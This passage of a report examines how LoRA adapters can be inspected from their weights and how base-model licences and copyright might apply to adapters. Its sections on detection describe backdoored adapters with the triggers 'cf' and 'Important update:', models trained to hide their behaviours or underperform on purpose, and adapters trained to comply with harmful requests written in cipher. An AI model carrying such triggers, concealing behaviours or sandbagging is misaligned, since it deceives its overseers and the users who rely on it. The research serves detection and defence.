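The t cancels in the multiplication, so every value of t gives the same product. With t = 0, the file contains the numbers 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, 0, 0, 1. With t = 100, it contains 1, 100, 0, 1 and 2, −100, 0, 1. The two adapters behave identically, but comparing their stored numbers would make them look very different. At any rank r, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for every invertible r × r matrix G.

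Singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this by splitting the product into separate patterns, each with an output direction u, an input direction v and a strength σ:

$$BA=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

In the example, one pattern multiplies the first input by 2 and the other multiplies the second input by 1, so the strengths are 2 and 1 for any t. The signs of u and v can still flip together without changing the pattern, so Han and colleagues use a rule to choose the signs.

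Computing the product of a large adapter just to decompose it would be slow. Han and colleagues therefore start with a QR decomposition, which splits B into a matrix Q_B, whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and a small r × r matrix R_B. They do the same to the transpose of A. The product is then

$$BA=Q_B\,M\,Q_A^{\top},\qquad M=R_B R_A^{\top}$$

and the small matrix M has the same strengths as the full product. For t = 0 and t = 1, the example gives

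$$M_{t=0}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{t=1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

SVD gives strengths of 2 and 1 for both of these matrices, even though they look different, and multiplying back by Q_B and Q_A gives the same directions. This shortcut took 0.78 milliseconds per pair of matrices, compared with 73 milliseconds for SVD on the full product.

### How W2T turns patterns into predictions

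W2T processes these patterns with two transformers, the type of network that most language models use. It first turns each pattern into a token by combining the two directions and adjusting the result according to the strength. The first transformer compares the patterns within each weight matrix and combines them into one token, counting stronger patterns more. The second compares these tokens across matrices, using labels for each matrix's layer and type. The output is a single list of numbers for the whole adapter, which a small final network uses to make the prediction.

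The language adapters in the experiments have rank 8 and change two matrices in each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, so W2T represents each adapter as 448 pattern tokens. When Han and colleagues gave the transformer the raw matrices instead of the standard form, scores fell close to those of ordinary networks.

### What W2T could predict

Han and colleagues trained W2T on four large collections of adapters, keeping a tenth of each for testing:

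- 10,177 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, each trained on 21 pictures of one person and labelled with 40 attributes, such as grey hair.
- 11,788 adapters for the same generator, each trained on one bird photograph and labelled with 312 attributes.
- 20,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on one short text and labelled with the emotions it expressed.
- 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, all trained on the science questions of ARC-Easy with different settings, and labelled with their accuracy.

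They compared W2T with three ordinary networks that read the raw matrices and with GLNet, a network designed to treat equivalent pairs of B and A alike. For the attributes, the table gives the probability, in per cent, that a method ranks an adapter with the attribute above one without it, so 50 is chance level. The last row gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well each method put adapters for the right task at the top of a list.

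| Prediction | Best ordinary network | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes | 60.7 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Bird attributes | 50.4 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Emotions in the training text | 51.8 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| ARC-Easy accuracy (average error, in points) | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Finding adapters for the same task | 27.8 | 44.0 | 65.7 |

W2T predicted face attributes well, but so did GLNet, which suggests that handling equivalent pairs matters more than the rest of W2T's design. W2T's emotion predictions were not much better than guessing, perhaps because training on one short text changes an adapter's weights only slightly.

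W2T's predicted accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual scores. But all these adapters learned from the same questions, with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 60, so W2T may mostly have estimated how much training each adapter had received. That would not help predict the accuracy of an adapter trained on something else.

The last row is a better test of unfamiliar adapters. Han and colleagues took the version of W2T trained to predict ARC-Easy accuracy and, without further training, used it to search 1,296 adapters for those trained on the same task as a given example. It scored 99.1 for ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, and 88.0 for programming. For GSM8K, a set of math problems, it scored only 25.0, while comparing the raw weights directly scored 33.4. This kind of search also needs an example adapter for each task. When the example was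 trained on a single item, the closest match was trained on the right task 38% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

### Other ways to map adapters

Adapter weights can be used as data for more than predicting labels. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on several thousand adapters that each taught an image generator one synthetic face. Moving an adapter along a single direction in the compressed space could change its face from full-haired to bald, and so could moving it along a single direction in the raw weights. The autoencoder could also be trained on adapters of ranks 1 and 2 together, although its error on rank-1 adapters was then about a third higher than when it was trained on rank 1 alone.

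This is a useful step because an inspector would need to compare adapters of many ranks. But the adapters all changed one base model and encoded faces, and Grävinghoff and colleagues did not test whether the map extends to adapters for other subjects, such as dog breeds. The 64,974 adapters also cover only 9,256 identities, so the training and test sets can contain near-copies of the same face, which probably makes the test scores too high.

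Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, looked instead at how an adapter changes the activity inside a model, which requires running the model with and without the adapter on the same text. Researchers often interpret this activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into a large dictionary of features that ideally each have a recognisable meaning. Prasanth K trained four adapters for Gemma-2-9B and tried to describe their effects with dictionaries that Google had built for the base model. The errors were larger than the effects, so assuming the adapters had no effect would have been more accurate. New dictionaries trained on the adapters' effects cut the error by 46% to 86%.

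This suggests that an assessor cannot rely on tools built to interpret a certified base model to reveal what an adapter adds. The evidence is thin, though, because the adapters were all trained on one dataset and their outputs on test prompts were identical to the base model's. Prasanth K also reports that the new features' closest matches among the old ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.071, and treats zero as the chance level. But the closest match among 16,384 random directions with this many dimensions would also be about 0.07. The adapters may therefore use genuinely new features, or many of the new dictionary's entries may have barely moved from their random starting values.

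### Finding hidden triggers

The highest scores have come from detecting backdoored adapters, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained such adapters to respond to either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". They suspected that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response would concentrate the weight change in a few strong patterns.

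Their detector calculates five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Two of them are the strongest pattern's share of the total strength, and the entropy, which is lower when a few patterns dominate:

$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad H=-\sum_j\pi_j\ln\pi_j,\qquad \pi_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

Strengths of 2 and 1 give E = 0.67 and H = 0.64. Strengths of 2.9 and 0.1 give E = 0.97 and H = 0.15, which would look more suspicious. The other statistics are the largest strength, the overall size of the change, and how much a few extreme entries stand out. A simple classifier combines all 20 numbers into a score.

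Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. It then classified all 100 new adapters correctly for each base model. But the new adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration set, so the result shows that the detector can recognise a familiar attack. They also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector and so do not adjust their training to avoid it.

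The warning signs differed between base models, so each needed its own detector. The extreme-entries statistic was the most informative for Llama, the strongest pattern's share (E) for Qwen, and the entropy (H) for Gemma. The overall size of the change was the least informative for all three. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 study of a smaller Qwen model, found that size statistics alone perfectly separated harmless adapters from backdoored ones. E and H can't distinguish between rank-1 adapters, because each has only one pattern, which makes E always 1 and H always 0.

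A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 7,000 adapters in a library of 100,000 harmless ones.

### Training a model to describe its own change

A label such as "backdoored" gives little idea of what an adapter does. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. They first made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which caused the model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of the resulting models to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

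For Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Another AI model's guesses, based on the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38 because the questions did not contain the secret code. The describing adapter also worked on adapters of higher rank and, less reliably, on full fine-tuning.

The method failed on a different kind of change. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 when asked to summarise news stories that a model had learned, barely better than the model scored without the describing adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the secret codes, and it got none of the 100 test cases right.

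Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got much broader results with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and more varied examples. Their eight categories of training behaviour included secret backdoors, harmful role-play and deliberate underperformance. They tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that their developers had trained them not to admit. An AI investigator using the introspection adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best method. This measure is generous because the investigator could make ten guesses per model.

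The introspection adapter also detected a kind of tampering that its training had not covered. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while refusing the same requests in plain text. A summary of the adapter's answers identified the lost refusals at least once for seven of the nine models, but it never mentioned the cipher. The adapter could help detect agents that lose their refusals during training on harmless recordings.

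Neither method works from the weight file alone, because the inspector has to run the altered model to get an answer. Each describing adapter also works only with variants of the base model it was trained on. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the task with the same restriction. Larger models give more accurate descriptions. Accuracy on held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion, so the method may work least well on the small models that run on phones.

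### Recovering an agent's instructions

*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to agentic skill. The researchers had a network turn skill documents like the ones Zhang and Qi used into adapters for Qwen3-8B, one per document. They then tried to recover each document from its adapter and counted how many of its key instructions reappeared. As a check, they ran each method on another skill's adapter, which should recover almost none of those instructions.

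| Method | Runs the adapter? | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned map from weights to text | no | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Keywords from the weights | no | 16.1% | 3.3% |
| Keywords and similar instructions | no | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Adapted model writes the document, with text clues | yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Adapted model writes the document, no clues | yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |

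The learned map did equally well when given the wrong adapter, so it was producing generic instructions and using almost no information from the weights. The keyword methods did use the weights. They translate the directions in which an adapter pushes the model into words, and 73% of the top 40 words appeared in the adapter's own document, compared with 11% in other documents. Another network picked the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters.

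An inspector could therefore learn from the weights alone that an adapter is about, say, code review. But the same document-to-adapter network made all of these adapters, and most had been trained in a way that stored the document's text directly. Adapters that people train separately on examples of behaviour are probably harder to read. Swadha and colleagues tried their trained writers on adapters that had learned only from answers, not from the document, and recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions, even with the adapter running. They note that such adapters are the common kind in practice.

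For these adapters, an AI agent ran the model with and without the adapter, compared the results and wrote a new skill document from the differences. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, these documents recovered 58% to 71% of the adapter's gain. One raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which cannot load the adapter, from 5% to 55%. But when the skill was easy to guess, an agent that improved its instructions by trial and error did as well without the adapter. The new document may therefore describe how to do a task without showing what the adapter contained.

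### Whether a reader could recognise an agent

A reader trained on many agent adapters for one base model could probably recognise other adapters of the same kind. W2T can tell programming adapters from science ones, and training on recordings of tool use may leave a similarly distinctive mark on the weights. Recognising a new kind of agent training would be harder. Goel's describing adapter failed on types of change it had not been trained on, and Shenoy's did better only after training on a wide range of examples, none of which taught the model to use tools.

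Moving to another base model is harder still. Han and colleagues trained W2T on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters for version 1.5. It did nearly as well as a reader trained on version 1.5, but the two models are closely related and have the same architecture. A Llama reader cannot directly process an adapter for a model with matrices of a different size, and the backdoor detectors needed separate calibration even among models with similar numbers of weights.

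Predictions made from the adapter alone are also limited, because the adapter contains only a change to the model. Lin and colleagues found that one weight difference could improve some snapshots of a model and badly damage others, so no single prediction could be right for all of them. An adapter that only brings back a skill surviving in the base model, as with the mathematics model that had lost its tool use, might look like little more than a small adjustment. A good prediction would have to use both the adapter and the base model.

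A direct test of whether an adapter's weights can predict its agentic skill would need thousands of adapters for one base model, some from agent training and some from other work, and a measured success rate for each on the same tool tasks. To show that it could recognise new kinds of agents, the predictor would also have to work on adapters trained with tools and methods not used in its training data. With 5,000 adapters and 200 tasks each, measuring the success rates alone would take a million agent runs, and much of this work would have to be repeated for a base model with a new architecture.

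### Running the adapter

The alternative is to load the adapter and give the model tasks. This measures the skill itself, with the base model and harness that people will use. It also works for any kind of adapter, including new kinds. But testing 100,000 adapters on 200 tasks each would take 20 million agent runs, some of which would need dozens of model calls.

A test can also find only the skills it covers, as the experiments by Ge and by Shekar and Krishnan showed. Backdoors are an extreme case, because the test has to include something close to a trigger the inspector doesn't know. Weight inspection avoids this problem because it needs no test inputs.

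A host could use a quick scan of the weights to choose which adapters to run first. This would make sense for backdoors, where such scans have succeeded in limited tests. For agentic skill, a host would do better to choose by simpler signs, such as a description that mentions tools, until someone has shown that scanning the weights works. A low score from an untested scan would be no reason to skip running the adapter. Han and colleagues themselves caution against treating such predictions as definitive judgements about a model's capability or safety.

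### Merged checkpoints

Han and colleagues did not test W2T on merged adapters. A merged checkpoint has no separate B and A to inspect, so an inspector first has to identify the base model and subtract its weights. SVD can then split the difference into patterns, as it does for an ordinary adapter. If the publisher has not named the base model, the inspector can look for one whose matrices exactly match those the adapter left unchanged. Subtracting the wrong release would mix the adapter's change with the training differences between that release and the true base model.

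Even with the right base model, rounding can make the subtraction inexact. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 would leave it at 0.5 after rounding. If the publisher merged several models, subtraction gives only the sum of their changes. A total of +0.02 for one weight could come from +0.03 and −0.01, or from +0.01 twice, and a model trained to interpret single-purpose adapters would have seen few such mixtures.

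An inspector can load a describing adapter directly onto the merged checkpoint, which avoids the subtraction. The inspector still has to know which base model the checkpoint came from to choose a matching adapter. Of these methods, only testing the checkpoint on tasks works without identifying the base model.

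## Whether the Llama and Gemma licences reach an adapter published alone

A host that works out what an adapter does still needs grounds for removing it. The company that made the base model may have grounds under its licence for the weights. Google's older Gemma terms are broad enough to cover an adapter. Meta's Llama licence is unclear on this, and the licence for Google's newest Gemma models requires almost nothing of people who make adapters. No court appears to have decided whether a base model's licence covers an adapter published alone.

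### Vicuna's published weight difference

In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, the first Llama model, to researchers who applied for access, for non-commercial use. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations shared on the website ShareGPT to make Vicuna. It published only the difference between the two models' weights, which it called a delta. LMSYS explained in its release notes, *vicuna weights version*, that it did this to comply with the LLaMA licence. Users could not use the delta directly, as LMSYS warned in its *Vicuna Model Card*, and had to get the original LLaMA weights and add the delta to them.

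Nobody can recover LLaMA's weights from the delta alone. If a LLaMA weight was 0.500 and fine-tuning moved it to 0.530, the delta contains 0.030, but it would contain the same value if the weight had moved from 0.200 to 0.230. Releasing the delta instead of the full weights saved no storage, so the only purpose was to respect the licence.

It worked only as long as nobody published the sum. Someone uploaded a repository called *Vicuna-7B*, whose description gives its recipe as the LLaMA weights plus version 1.1 of the delta. The uploader labelled it with Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use, although Meta had restricted LLaMA to non-commercial use. The upload also exposed the base model, because anyone could now subtract LMSYS's delta from the full Vicuna weights and recover LLaMA, apart from small rounding errors:

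$$\theta_{\text{LLaMA}} = \theta_{\text{Vicuna}} - \tau$$

LMSYS later stopped releasing Vicuna as a delta. According to a later edition of its release notes, only the first version still needed one. According to LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5*, the group built version 1.5 from Llama 2 and released it under Meta's Llama 2 licence, which allowed people to distribute modified versions.

The Vicuna delta is a useful precedent for adapters, but a weak legal one. It shows only that LMSYS thought it could publish a change to LLaMA without publishing LLaMA itself. LMSYS still put a non-commercial licence on the delta, so it did not treat the file as unrestricted.

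### What the Llama licence leaves undefined

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), effective April 5, 2025, lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the model. However, a company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission. Anyone who distributes the "Llama Materials", any "derivative works" of them, or a product that contains either must include a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama".

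The Llama Materials are Meta's weights, code and documentation, or any portion of them. An adapter holds none of Meta's weights, so it is hard to call it a portion of the Llama Materials or a product that contains them. Whether these conditions apply to an adapter therefore depends on whether it is a derivative work, a term Meta does not define. Meta's answers to developers' questions use the phrase "derivative models through fine-tuning", which suggests that Meta counts a complete fine-tuned model as a derivative work but does not settle whether it counts a 6 MB adapter that cannot run by itself.

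Under the Llama licence, anyone who uses the Llama Materials to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". Training an adapter plainly uses the Llama Materials, but it is unclear whether an adapter is itself an AI model. One could argue that the improved model is the base model and the adapter together, and that someone who publishes the adapter alone has distributed only part of it. The more natural reading is probably that the adapter counts, because people upload adapters to model libraries and call them models.

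Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* required people who passed on a derivative work to include a copy of the agreement. With Llama 3, Meta also required the names of models trained with it to begin with "Llama 3". By the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, the naming rule also covered models trained on Llama's outputs. If an adapter counts as an AI model, an agent adapter trained on recordings of a Llama agent would need a name beginning with "Llama", even if it was made for a Qwen model.

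Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. The termination clause does not mention derivative works, and under another clause people own the derivative works they make. An adapter's maker who lost the licence would therefore have to delete the base model but could argue that the adapter may stay online. Other people could keep using the adapter with their own copies of Llama.

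### Licences that cover adapters

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on April 1, 2026, leaves less room for doubt. It applies to the Gemma models before Gemma 4 and covers "Model Derivatives" as well as Gemma itself. Google defines these in three ways:

- modifications to Gemma;
- works based on Gemma;
- any other model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs, so that it performs similarly to Gemma.

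The last item describes distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. It fits an agent adapter poorly because the maker wants Gemma to behave differently. But an adapter is a stored modification to Gemma, and its maker calculated its weights by running Gemma, so it would be hard to argue that the file is not at least a work "based on" Gemma. Google used the same definition in an earlier version of the terms, and nearly the same one in *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which covers its models for medicine.

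The consequences are heavier than under the Llama licence. Anyone who shares a Model Derivative must give recipients a copy of the terms, pass on Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision, mark any modified files and include a notice. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the maker must delete every copy of Gemma and of its Model Derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use it reasonably believes breaks the terms, although it could hardly do so for an adapter running on someone's own computer.

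The July 2024 community licence from Stability AI, which makes image generators, explicitly covers adapters. It applies to any derivative work under US copyright law, and also to any model based on a Stability model or its output, "including 'fine tune' and 'low-rank adaptation' models". Because the licence lists these models separately, the company does not have to prove that copyright law treats an adapter as a derivative work. People who distribute such an adapter must include the licence and display "Powered by Stability AI". If they break the terms and the company ends the agreement, they must stop using the adapter and delete it.

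### Apache 2.0 and MIT

On April 2, 2026, Google released its newest models, Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, instead of its own terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents this as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service". People had already made more than 100,000 variants of earlier Gemma models, and the older terms still apply to those.

Apache 2.0 lets people use, modify and redistribute a work for any purpose, including commercially. Anyone who redistributes the work or a derivative must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files. The licence's definition of derivative works excludes works that "remain separable from" the original. The drafters had ordinary software in mind, such as a program that calls a library. An adapter in its own file seems to fit the exclusion well, since users can load and unload it without changing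 the base model. If a court disagreed, the adapter's maker would have to do little more than include the licence and some notices.

The MIT licence requires people to keep a copyright notice in all copies or "substantial portions" of the software, and an adapter contains no portion of the base model. Many of the agent experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were released under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek uses MIT-style licences. Much of the work on agent adapters therefore starts from base models whose developers have given up almost all control over later changes.

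Meta has released models for agents under both permissive and more restrictive terms. In August 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights designed to run agents on personal hardware. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0. In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark, a model for agents and coding with 816 billion weights, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before they sell access to Muse Spark or its derivative outputs through an online service. As reported, this restriction would affect a large company that runs an adapter for customers but would have little effect on a person who uploads an adapter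 file.

| Licence | Wording that might cover an adapter | Does using only the adapter count as accepting the terms? | Must a maker delete the adapter after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | "derivative works", undefined | Probably not | Not mentioned |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | "modifications to Gemma" and "works based on Gemma" | Yes | Yes |
| Stability AI community licence | "low-rank adaptation" models | Yes | Yes |
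| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer) | Derivative works, except separable ones | No | No |
| MIT | "substantial portions" of the software | No | No |

### The maker and the downloader

These definitions are the licences' own terms, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Copyright binds everyone, but it restricts only certain acts, mainly copying a protected work, distributing copies of it and making new works from it. Contract and copyright affect the person who trains an adapter differently from the person who downloads it.

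The maker has almost certainly entered into a contract. Meta and Google treat any use of the model as acceptance of their terms, and training an adapter means running the base model thousands of times. Many people also click a button to accept the terms before downloading the model. Someone who trains through a service such as Tinker still uses the model, although the service does the copying and the maker never downloads the base weights. The maker must therefore follow the terms, including the naming rule and the restrictions on use. A court would still have to decide the damages for a breach, and because Meta and Google give these models away, they would find it hard to prove that they lost money when someone named an adapter wrongly.

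Copyright would give the companies stronger remedies against the maker, such as court orders against further distribution and, in the United States, fixed damages without proof of loss. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a bot that played World of Warcraft, a US federal appeals court held that breaking a licence infringes copyright only if the broken term is a condition of the licence and the breach involves a right that copyright reserves to the owner. A rule about notices on distributed copies might pass this test, but a ban on building a harmful agent probably would not, since copyright does not reserve harmful uses to the owner.

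Google's older Gemma terms treat anyone who uses a Model Derivative as having agreed to them, which would include someone who received only the adapter. American courts usually require more than use to find that someone agreed. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms that the shop had only linked at the bottom of its web pages, because he had no real notice of them. A person who downloads an adapter with no mention of Google would have a good argument that no contract exists.

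That argument has limited practical value, because the adapter does nothing until the downloader loads the base model. Loading Llama 4 counts as accepting Meta's agreement, and Google defines Gemma as its listed models "regardless of the source". Once the terms apply to the base model, they also restrict what the downloader does with the base model and adapter together. The Llama licence can therefore limit how people use an adapter even if it does not cover the adapter file. It probably cannot stop the file from circulating among people who have not yet loaded the base model.

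### Whether copyright protects weights

The companies' copyright claims depend on someone owning a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights and model outputs are largely not copyrightable, which makes it unclear whether a developer has anything to license. They also found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms.

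The main difficulty is authorship. US copyright protects original human expression, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine cannot be the author. People choose a model's architecture, data and reward, but an algorithm sets each weight.

Developers have some arguments that copyright protects weights. US law protects computer programs, which it defines as sets of instructions that bring about a result in a computer, and weights could fit that definition. It also protects a creative selection or arrangement of unprotected material, such as the choice of training data. The United Kingdom's 1988 copyright act also protects works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author.

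The developer's choices are a weaker basis for copyright in weights than they seem. Two training runs with the same architecture, data and settings, but different random starting points, produce entirely different weights. Those choices are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the particular numbers that a copyist would copy. A court could still decide that weights as a whole deserve protection, but no developer has yet taken the question to a final judgment. The same doubt applies to adapters, so someone who uploads one under a strict licence may have no copyright to enforce.

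If copyright does not protect weights, developers would have to rely on contract, which US law also limits. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence on a telephone directory that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed claims against a company that had copied public posts from X, partly because X was trying to create a private copyright system of its own. Henderson and Lemley similarly think that model terms can create "quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". The outcome for model licences may depend on whether a court follows the reasoning in *ProCD* or *X Corp.*

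### Cheat codes and extra levels

Even if copyright protects the base model, its developer would have to show that a separate adapter is a derivative work of it. American courts have not considered this question for AI models. However, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Meta's and Google's terms require disputes to be heard, has twice considered it for video game add-ons.

*Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, a device that sat between a game cartridge and a Nintendo console. It replaced particular values sent from the cartridge, which could give a player extra lives or make a character stronger. It did not change the cartridge, and the effects ended when the player removed the device. The court held that a derivative work must incorporate the protected work in some concrete or permanent form, and that the Game Genie did not. It added that players who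 altered their own games at home were in any case making fair use of them.

*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) reached the opposite result. Micro Star collected 300 levels that players had built for Duke Nukem 3D and sold them on a disc. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for which pictures from the game's library to show and where. The court still held that the levels were probably infringing, because the files described the resulting scenes in exact detail and those scenes were in effect sequels to the Duke Nukem story.

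An adapter resembles both the Game Genie and a level file. When software keeps A and B separate, the base model's file stays the same and the adapter alters the results as they pass through, as the Game Genie did. But an adapter is permanent, like a level file, and together with the base model it determines every weight of the merged model exactly.

The court in *Micro Star* also remarked that the levels worked only with Duke Nukem 3D, and that it would have ruled differently if another game could have used the files to tell a different story. Most adapters work properly only with the base model they came from, as Chen and colleagues found with their film-tagging adapters.

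The Game Genie is still the closer comparison for an adapter published alone. The Duke Nukem levels used the game's characters, setting and story, which copyright protected even without the artwork. A base model has none of these. If copyright protects anything in it, it protects the particular numbers, and the adapter repeats none of them. A developer could reply that the adapter is a plan for making the merged weights, which are an altered copy of the base model's, and a judge might agree. That would be a new extension of *Micro Star*, though, and the games cases bind only courts in one part of the United States.

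### The merged checkpoint

Merging the adapter into the base model removes most of these doubts, because the merged checkpoint contains an exact copy of every matrix that the adapter did not change. If copyright protects the base model, publishing the merged checkpoint without permission would infringe, because it copies much of that model.

The contract terms are also clearer for a merged model. A merged Llama model is a product that contains Llama Materials, so its publisher must include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". Google instead tells developers, in its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, to leave "gemma" out of their model's own name and mention it after the name or in the description. Even under Apache 2.0, the publisher of a merged checkpoint has to include the licence and mark the files that changed.

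The maker of an agentic skill can therefore have different legal duties depending on how they package it. A maker who wants to avoid the base model's licence has a reason to publish only the adapter, which works just as well for anyone who already has the base model. A regulator who relied on licences would have the clearest grounds against merged checkpoints and the weakest against adapters published alone, which are smaller and easier to share.

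### Getty Images and GEMA

In two judgments from November 2025, European courts considered whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. Their reasoning gives some idea of how a court might treat an adapter, though neither case was about one.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency argued in the High Court in London that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its pictures, and that Stability AI had imported this copy into the United Kingdom by offering the model for download. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a set of weights, but rejected the import claim because the weights did not store the pictures and never had. In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on this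 point.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court held that the weights therefore contained the lyrics, and that storing them there was a form of copying, even though they were encoded only as numbers that determine probabilities. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

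The High Court and the Munich court differ on whether weights can hold a copy, but both asked whether the model contained the work. An adapter does not contain the base model under either approach. It fails the High Court's test because it never stored the base weights, and it fails the Munich test because nobody can extract them from it, since the same update BA is compatible with any base matrix W. A merged checkpoint would meet both tests because it stores the base weights in readable form.

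An adapter could still contain a copy of works it was trained on. If a maker trained one on song lyrics until the model could recite them, the adapter might be a copy of the lyrics under the Munich court's reasoning. The songwriters would then have a claim, but the base model's developer would not. Neither judgment decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights, and neither considered whether a change to a model is a derivative work of that model.

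### How licences disappear

Licence terms stay with a model only if each person who adapts it passes them on, and a large study found that many people do not. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced the licences of 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets on Hugging Face into 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the cases in which a project used a model, the developers dropped restrictive terms and released the result under a permissive licence.

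That figure covers software that uses models, not models adapted from other models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. They found that licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones as people adapted models, often in breach of the original terms. Uploaders choose the licence label themselves, so some of this drift may come from carelessness and some from misunderstanding who can change a licence.

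Licence information is easier to lose with adapters, because an adapter need not name its base model, and without that name a downloader cannot look up the licence. Merges can also combine models from several people who each labelled theirs differently.

If a chain of reposts drops Meta's licence terms, Meta could lose its contract claim against later users but keep its copyright claim. Contract depends on notice, and a person who has seen only an Apache label on a Llama model has probably not agreed to Meta's terms. The uploader who added that label cannot give away Meta's rights, so if copyright protects the weights, someone who innocently copies the model can still infringe. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, Meta would have neither claim against that person.

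### Adapters in court

The nearest decision on an adapter comes from China, where a company in Hangzhou ran a service on which users trained and shared LoRA adapters for an image generator. Some uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and published adapters that let others generate new pictures of him. In 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held the company liable for helping its users infringe the character's copyright, and an appeal court upheld the decision. The claim came from the holder of the rights in Ultraman rather than the developer of the base model, so the courts did not have to decide whether the adapters were derivative works of that model or whether the model's licence covered them.

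A court may not decide this question soon. Only the developer can enforce its licence, and it has little to gain from suing a hobbyist over a free file. Sending a copyright notice to the file's host is cheaper than suing. In 2023, Meta used such a notice to have GitHub remove a tool for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights, without a court ruling on whether Meta held any copyright in them. A notice against an adapter would be harder to justify, because it is doubtful that an adapter is a copy of the model.

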